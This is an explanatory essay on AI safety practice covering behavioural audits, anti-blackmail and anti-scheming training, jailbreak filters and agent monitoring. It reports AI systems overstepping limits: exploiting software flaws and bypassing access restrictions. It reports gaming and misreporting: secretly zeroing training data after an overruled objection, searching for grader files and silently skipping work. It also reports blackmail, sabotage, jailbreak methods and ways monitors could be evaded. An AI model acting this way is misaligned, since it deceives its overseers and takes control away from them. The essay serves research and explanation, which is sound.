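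Nevan Wichers and colleagues report that instructing models to misbehave during training makes them behave better afterwards. But developers must know or guess which bad habit the training will encourage. The method aims to stop that habit from spreading, but it does not fix the training task that rewards it.

### How an audit produces a score

Developers need a way to tell whether training has improved a model's behavior in situations the training didn't cover. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes automated auditing, which uses three models. An auditor model gets a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or an AI system that people will shut down unless it harms them. The auditor tries to make a target model misbehave, and a judge model grades the transcript. Leike considers this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment that Anthropic has.

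Claude Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behavior and about 1.05 for cooperating with misuse on Anthropic's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on the model, gives these scores.

Such a score is an average across transcripts, so it doesn't give a failure rate. An average of 1.4 could mean that 40% of the transcripts scored 2 and the rest scored a faultless 1, or that 4.4% scored 10 and the rest scored 1, which would be far more alarming. The average also depends on which scenarios the auditor explores. It can help to compare models that went through the same audit, but it doesn't show how often any of them misbehaves in ordinary work.

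*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators are mostly from the same family as the models they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared two auditors and found no evidence that models favoured themselves. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't rule out both auditors overlooking the same problem.

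In 2025 Anthropic used the same method to audit OpenAI's models as well as its own. It found no model "egregiously misaligned", though every model showed some concerning behavior. Models may behave better when they recognize a test. *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that suppressing this recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior in audits of that model.

### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

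After the 2025 blackmail tests, Anthropic had to work out where the behavior came from. Its training might have rewarded similar behavior by accident, or the behavior might have come from pretraining and safety training had failed to remove it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic now think the second explanation is largely right.

In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Partly for this reason, the researchers suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in science fiction would.

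Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They averaged misconduct over three staged scenes in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenes like the test, in which the model resists temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
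| Similar scenes, with answers that discuss values and ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The 15% surprised the researchers because the model had resisted a temptation much like the one in the test in every one of about 10,000 examples. Showing the model what to do helped much less than also showing it why. To get the better answers, the researchers gave the model instructions while it was writing, such as to be open and to respect human decisions, and removed them before training on the results.

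They also tried letting the reward model from RLHF choose the examples, which worked even worse than the simple selection that produced the 15%. They think the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such scenes. The drift penalty cannot fix this weakness, because the reward model had learned mostly from ordinary chats.

In the advice data, the user rather than the model is tempted to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Claude advises the user in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Claude then reviewed and rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that rewrite, misconduct was 19%, so almost all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

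Training on the advice data also improved results on a broader automated audit, while training on scenes like those in the test had not. This is the best evidence that Kutasov and colleagues changed the model's behavior beyond one kind of scene.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations unrelated to blackmail. In one experiment, a large collection of such texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a small model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning only trained the model to be harmless, so it was a weaker test than training that rewards success at coding.

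Anthropic made all of these measurements itself. The near-zero blackmail scores began with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the only released models trained on scenarios built to resemble the test. The scores are therefore more informative starting with Claude Opus 4.5, the next model to benefit from the new methods.

Those zeros may be unreliable, because Anthropic published the blackmail test in 2025 and the pretraining data of its later models may include descriptions of it. The experiments in the table avoid this problem because Anthropic had pretrained Sonnet 4 before publishing the test. They also compare the same model with and without each set of examples. They are therefore better evidence for the remedy than the later models' perfect scores.

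### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried deliberative alignment on scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. Scheming is harder to measure because a model that stops showing signs of it after training may have become honest or just better at hiding.

The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, because they did not expect current models to carry out long secret plans. Their policy for the model, at most a page long, forbade covert actions and strategic deception. It required the model to report violations, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it could not follow the rules.

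In the training scenes, the model had a task it could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, and the correct response was to refuse. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the researchers added almost identical scenes that had an honest solution and rewarded the model for finding it.

Other researchers built the tests separately, creating 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total. The tests covered failures that the training scenarios did not, including sabotage and deliberately poor performance. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

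Hobbhahn says that about six people spent days confirming the cases by reading the models' chains of thought, one of which was about as long as *Macbeth*. They counted a case only if the model had clearly reasoned its way to deception. A looser standard might double all the rates, both before and after training.

In the remaining failures, the model sometimes ignored the policy altogether and sometimes cited it but lied anyway. In rare cases, it made up a principle that required it to lie and then followed it.

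The improvement was much smaller in conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, such as when a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. In these conversations, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently from covert actions, so the figures are not directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the trained models had become more likely to recognise the other scenarios as tests. The result from realistic conversations is a modest success, and it is the better guide to what users would notice.

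Developers often continue training a model after its safety training, and customers may too. To test the effect, the researchers gave a model coding practice after its anti-scheming training, using over 100 times as much computing as that training had. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate. The model cited the policy less often, and it sometimes reasoned that being covert was bad but finishing the task was more important.

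In another experiment, researchers trained o4-mini to sabotage GPT-5 in secret and then gave it the anti-scheming training. Both sabotage and secrecy became less common. The model sometimes announced that it would sabotage GPT-5, did so, and then emailed people about it. Testers could still find situations in which it acted covertly.

Hobbhahn thinks a 30-fold reduction on unfamiliar tests is very large by the usual standards of machine learning. But he calls it a small step towards preventing scheming, because a future model might actively resist its training. He regards training these models as the easy version of the problem, since only the GPT-5 experiment gave a model a hidden goal, and even that model wasn't told to resist the anti-scheming training.

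### Better audits and a higher risk rating

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how the model performed in tests. In its 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by a significant margin. According to the summary *Section 4a*, Anthropic also wrote in the card that the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released. Both can be true because, as Boaz Barak pointed out, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

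The improvement was large in some tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another part of the summary, gives Mythos Preview a failure rate of 0.8% in one test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The new model was much less dependable once something had already started to go wrong. In a different test, where testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, it acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

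Newer models have not always done better. Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in behavioral tests, according to *Claude Fable 5*. But in July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the automated audit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. The company had become less certain after its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests.

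Anthropic says those models had received their normal safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring it adds for customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models had been wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access. That makes the incidents weaker evidence of bad intentions. But good behavior that depends on accurate information about the surroundings offers limited protection, because people often give agents wrong information by mistake.

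Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, keeps the rating at low. Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks most often of the models tested and refused malicious requests least often. Training a model to refuse fewer requests from honest security workers may also make it easier for criminals to use, and Anthropic relies on other safeguards to compensate.

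The rating was still low for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides such ratings largely by feel.

Later that month, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, partly to raise its alignment standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called the delay a precaution and said no incident had caused it.

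### Acting without permission

Newer models often overstep to finish a task. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases, it bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents.

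These cases are consistent with Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, in which the company wrote that it did not think the model had dangerous long-term goals but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to complete its work. Training against blackmail might not reduce this willingness much, since a model that would never threaten anyone can still try to get around an access restriction that blocks its task.

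Models also sometimes override human decisions because they disagree with them. Lynch and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional Google DeepMind project that was about to train away a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Gemini had already objected, and the project leader had told it the decision was final. Gemini replaced the training data with zeros so the run would appear to work but change nothing, then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked specific questions.

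Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in seven and Claude Opus 4.7 in two, but these models told the team each time. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by looking for failures in certain models, so the numbers do not rank the models fairly. They still show that a model can be honest about what it did and yet take a decision away from the people in charge. Teaching models to reason about ethics could conceivably make this more common by giving them more grounds for objecting.

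Reward hacking has a more obvious cause. Hobbhahn suspects that companies train models on many exercises in which cheating is the best way to score well. He thinks a penalty for lying won't stop the cheating while it still gets the best score. Late in a long period of reinforcement learning, one of OpenAI's internal models began some tests by searching for the grader's files before looking at the task.

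Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating. Ryan Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 fits this. The model had the improved safety training and scored zero on the blackmail test, yet it often skipped parts of his projects without telling him. Its safety training and the rest of its training seem to have taught it different lessons about honesty, and a developer would have to fix the exercises to remove the conflict.

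### Who deserves the credit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the strongest example of a method from safety researchers that reached a very large number of people. Christiano, Leike and Amodei were all concerned about AI safety when they worked on it. RLHF also made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, came out later that year.

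Defenders of the field can say that it produced a working method, RLHF, before most companies knew they needed one. Critics can reply that companies would have needed models to follow instructions anyway and would have found another way to train them. They can also argue that RLHF did harm, because a useful chatbot attracted money and competitors and left less time to solve the harder problems.

Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to get a simple method working before they could make much progress on the problems it leaves unsolved. He thought the work had had a fairly small effect on the speed of AI development, partly because companies could have made models useful in other ways, such as training them to imitate good examples. But he warned against assuming that any progress on RLHF is progress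 on alignment.

This dispute is unlikely to end, because nobody can rerun the past decade without RLHF. RLHF's commercial success is weak evidence that safety research can solve problems that companies have no other reason to solve. RLHF also trains a model to do what its trainer rewards, which may not be safe. In a footnote to *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says it would be "pretty easy" to use similar methods to make an evil version of Claude that was just as clever.

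The safety field deserves clearer credit for the newer results. Researchers discovered the blackmail behavior in staged tests, though companies also have commercial reasons to stop their agents from blackmailing people. The anti-scheming work likewise addressed a danger that OpenAI expects mainly from future models.

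## Filters that block dangerous requests

Some users can still get dangerous help from a model trained to refuse, so companies also put filters around their most capable models. A filter checks the user's request and the model's answer, and it can block the answer even when the model fails to refuse. Developers can switch a filter on and off without changing the model, which makes its effect easier to measure than the effect of safety training.

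Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company built them to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on nearly every question. To make such a weapon, someone with no scientific training would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and could not tell which answers were wrong. An attack that worked once or twice would not get that person far, but a universal jailbreak might.

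### Written rules and a threshold

The developers start with a constitution, a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without permitted examples to learn from, a classifier might block anything that mentioned chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks, so the classifiers also learn from disguised requests. The developers mix in harmless material from contractors. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

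Two language models, fine-tuned on the examples, serve as classifiers. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. Because the check runs during generation, users can read the answer as the model writes it.

Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on wrongful refusals. One limit was that the filter could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point on a collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations.

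### The 2025 results

The published results come from different versions of the filter. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get answers to ten dangerous questions. About 183 of them actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the most successful participant got six answers across all the methods they submitted.

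However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict for commercial use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, which included kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data, this filter reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. But it had faced only automated attacks, because the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype.

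Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part of the defence contributed, using a sample of requests from the human attackers. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

A filter that rarely refuses harmless requests can still block far more honest users than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 requests in every million are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly refuses 0.38% of the rest would block 95 dangerous requests and about 3,800 harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, so students and chemists would be wrongly refused more often than other users.

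### Cheaper filters inside the model

Anthropic's later design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with the request because an answer can look harmless on its own. The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the older filter, so Anthropic added a first stage that uses less computing, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it does not refuse anything itself.

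The cheapest first stage uses work that the protected model has already done. As a model processes each token, it produces a large set of internal numbers, which researchers call activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that RLHF uses to turn a gap between scores into a probability. On a Google model with 27 billion weights, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for even a small separate language model.

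Training the probe is difficult because each example has a single label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with several innocent sentences. If the probe had to label those sentences harmful, it would learn to raise false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made its errors count most where its harm score was highest, so that it could give an innocent opening a low score. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

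In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

Human testers attacked each version. In the table below, a serious weakness means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

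| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Real traffic refused | Computing used by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version's clearest advantage is that it uses only 3.5% of the computing that the older filter used. It may also be harder to break, but testers found too few weaknesses to be sure. At the rate for the two-stage version without a probe, they would have expected to find one or two in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. Wrongful refusals fell less than a comparison with the 2025 paper suggests, because the older filter in this table refused only 0.073% of traffic, already far below the earlier figure of 0.38%.

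The final version's refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter scored real traffic without acting on the results. Such a trial can measure how often a filter would refuse requests, but not how many real attackers would get past it, because nobody knows which users are attackers.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

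OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes activation classifiers, which can stop GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in that family, while they are writing an unsafe answer. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the safeguards prevent, since some of the blocked activity may be legitimate. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

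Filters may also stop some harm that no user intended. OpenAI designed the cybersecurity classifiers for GPT-6 Astra partly to block attacks that the model carries out without permission, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, switched the classifiers off to see what the model would attempt, so its results don't show how many attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

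### How long it takes to break a filter

The UK institute also measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. Experts broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

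The institute partly credits companies' newer layers of defence, including Constitutional Classifiers. But two systems are too few to establish a general trend, and the results vary widely between subjects and companies. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, said in a talk that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Between companies, he said, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

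More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to companies' investment in defences.

The institute has also bypassed later safeguards within hours. In spring 2026 it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI provided. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the July launch, some within hours. Its testers had extensive information about the system that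 ordinary attackers would lack.

These times don't exceed the seven hours in the 2025 report, but they are for cybersecurity instead of biology, so they don't show that progress has stopped. They suggest that a skilled team can still break a leading company's newest safeguards within a working day. The institute has also developed an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

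### Half the attacks within ten attempts

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. This figure appears to measure a different problem from the results for Constitutional Classifiers, which sound much better.

The update gives the figure alongside results for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The user may have no part in the attack. Aikido Security, a software-security company, reproduces a chart from the report's 2026 edition that shows prompt-injection results for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025.

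If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would have about a 6.7% chance on each. A safeguard could therefore stop 93% of attempts and still fail half the time against someone who tried ten times. Agents are especially vulnerable because an attacker can often place instructions in many documents.

Newer models do better against known attacks. In OpenAI's test of prompt injection through search and other tools, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, on a scale where 1 is best. New attacks may succeed more often than known ones.

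### What it costs an attacker

A filter that experts can break may still be too difficult or expensive for other people to defeat. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of breaking such filters (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It tested 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques against each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

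Finding a jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200 for each model. But the UK institute, with more expertise and information, found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. These results suggest that the better filters stop attackers who rely on public techniques but don't stop experts.

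The difficulty of finding a jailbreak may not deter many people if one person can find it and share it. Others can then copy the attack with almost no effort until the company fixes the weakness, so the speed of fixes matters as much as the strength of the filter. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. It also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, and it planned to continue these searches after release.

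Attackers can also switch to another model, so a filter that costs $14,200 to break provides little protection if the filter on a rival's equally useful model costs $58 to break. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its first common framework for judging the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The framework could make companies' filters easier to compare, but it does not require companies to improve weak ones.

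A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A person without scientific training would have trouble recognising the wrong answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

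Sharma and colleagues use a simple model, meant only as an illustration, to show how partial protection could help. The best participant got six detailed answers out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous project. If a project had ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be about 0.6%. The model probably overstates the protection, since attackers can try again or look for missing information elsewhere.

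### Harm built from innocent requests

Attackers and honest users ask many of the same questions, so filters share the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor identified in training models to refuse. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues graded the attacks on their prototype, their automated grader had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from information that would help someone make a weapon, even though it was given the dangerous question the attacker was trying to answer.

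OpenAI uses automated systems to search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single request would reveal. It also gives some sensitive abilities only to cybersecurity and biology workers it trusts. A patient attacker could still split the questions across several accounts or AI companies.

The same ambiguity can make safeguards obstruct people trying to prevent harm. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models hindered the investigation, so it used GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

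### Models that anyone can download

GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights and anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer can put a filter on its own service, but people who download the model can leave the filter out. They can also cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests. If someone finds a weakness, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

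Davies says that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data might work better, because the model would have less to reveal. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning some harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but the institute doesn't yet know how precise or effective the method can be in practice.

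Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and the institute's 2025 report put the gap at four to eight months. Filters on closed models can therefore delay when a dangerous ability becomes widely available at low cost. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", time in which governments and companies can strengthen other defences.

In December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help. The simulation had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. If the gap is still four to eight months and applies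 to hacking as well as general ability, people could be running similarly capable models without any filter by mid-2027.

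## Monitoring what models think and do

Misuse filters look for forbidden subjects, but an agent can do serious damage on a task that doesn't involve any, for instance by deleting the wrong files while cleaning up a server. To catch such failures, developers use monitors, which are AI systems that read a record of what a model thought and did and flag anything that looks wrong. A trajectory is the full record of a task, from the first instruction to the last action.

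### From the first warning to a pause

By March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by one of its researchers. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and the more serious cases reached people within 30 minutes. It caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other copies of themselves to get past restrictions. At that point OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming in real work.

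OpenAI also monitored its most advanced reinforcement learning, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It closed much of that gap after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the requirement covers all tool use.

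The new monitor works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers, which OpenAI also uses against misuse, inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. If they detect something suspicious, they pass the case to automated investigators, which use more computing as the case becomes more worrying. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards.
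3. The system alerts people. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes after the monitor first picks up the activity.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under the last rule, doubt leads to a pause. But if both steps take the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first warning, which is long enough to do a lot of harm. The system also adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches, though this varies widely between tasks.

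Investigators need to see the whole sequence of steps because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something harmful. This matters more as agents work for longer. In July OpenAI described a model that often kept looking for another way forward when it reached the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's response included a monitor that reviews the entire trajectory of a long session.

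In September OpenAI extended a similar system to customers who use Astra with tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that this monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to let the agent continue. The monitor doesn't approve each action in advance, so an agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes. It also can't pause a conversation when a customer's software sends separate requests with nothing to link them.

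Monitoring can also help developers make failures less common. The technology news site IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor caught an agent trying to get around a restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI was responding to a failure in real work, unlike Anthropic, whose fix for blackmail began with a staged scenario.

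Readers of the March post asked why anyone should trust a model to report on itself, since one copy of GPT-5.4 might choose not to report another that began to scheme. The OpenAI researcher agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion. He said that it checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models, and that the misbehavior seen so far came mostly from an obsession with finishing tasks. Older models may be less likely to share a new model's faults, but they are also less able to understand its work.

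### Why the chain of thought is useful

If an agent doesn't report a serious bug in a program, it may have missed the bug, or it may have found it and deliberately left it out. Its actions could look the same in both cases, but its chain of thought might show which one happened.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model might reveal bad intentions in its reasoning. During reinforcement learning, developers usually score the final answer or the result of an action, and the reasoning matters only if it helps the model get a high score. A model may learn to leave such intentions out of its answers and still write them in its reasoning, because nothing has directly penalised it for doing so.

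The text can be useful to a monitor even if it leaves out some of the model's computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Anyone who knows that fact can still follow the working. The paper therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual computation, from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the text to predict something important about the model's behavior. Monitorability fails if the text omits the relevant information or if the monitor can't understand it.

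OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested chain-of-thought monitoring on 24 sets of tasks. Reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than reading only actions and answers in almost every setting. Models that reasoned longer were usually easier to monitor. Asking a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped, mainly because its new chain of thought was more revealing than its answer.

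Given these results, developers can get reasoning that is easier to monitor by using a smaller model and having it reason for longer. Such a model can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, but it needs more computing to do the same work and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The comparison is tentative because the researchers trained each model only once, and one model did not fit the overall pattern.

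### How to score a monitor

A monitor that flags everything will catch every failure, and one that flags nothing will never raise a false alarm. To give both of them a bad score, OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases caught) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

Both of those useless monitors score 0, while one that decides by tossing a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.81.

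Researchers also need to know which cases are bad. In some tests, they can check the result directly, for example whether a program cheated. In others, they know the few ways to solve a problem and ask the monitor which one the model used.

Tests are hardest to score when researchers change something, for example by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, and check whether the monitor detects its influence. If the model gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 70% with it, the hint accounts for 50 of the 70 percentage points, or about 71% of those answers. Researchers can't tell from a single run whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, so the score has to allow for the roughly 29% that the hint didn't cause.

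With only 30 runs of each version, chance can make a useless hint appear to work. The monitor would then lose points for failing to detect an influence that never existed. To reduce this problem, Guan and colleagues use 18 runs of each version to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other 12 to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would tend to select questions on which luck had exaggerated the effect.

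The correction changed one important result. In an earlier analysis, a model seemed to become harder to monitor late in training, based on a test of whether a monitor could tell when the model was deliberately underperforming. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped deliberately underperforming, which left too few cases to measure. Monitorability tests need examples of bad behavior, and better-behaved models produce fewer of them.

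### Why developers avoid training on the reasoning

OpenAI's deliberative alignment does not reward models for reassuring reasoning, and penalizing bad reasoning is risky for a similar reason. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning may stop misbehaving, but it may instead continue and stop writing about it, which would leave the developer without a warning.

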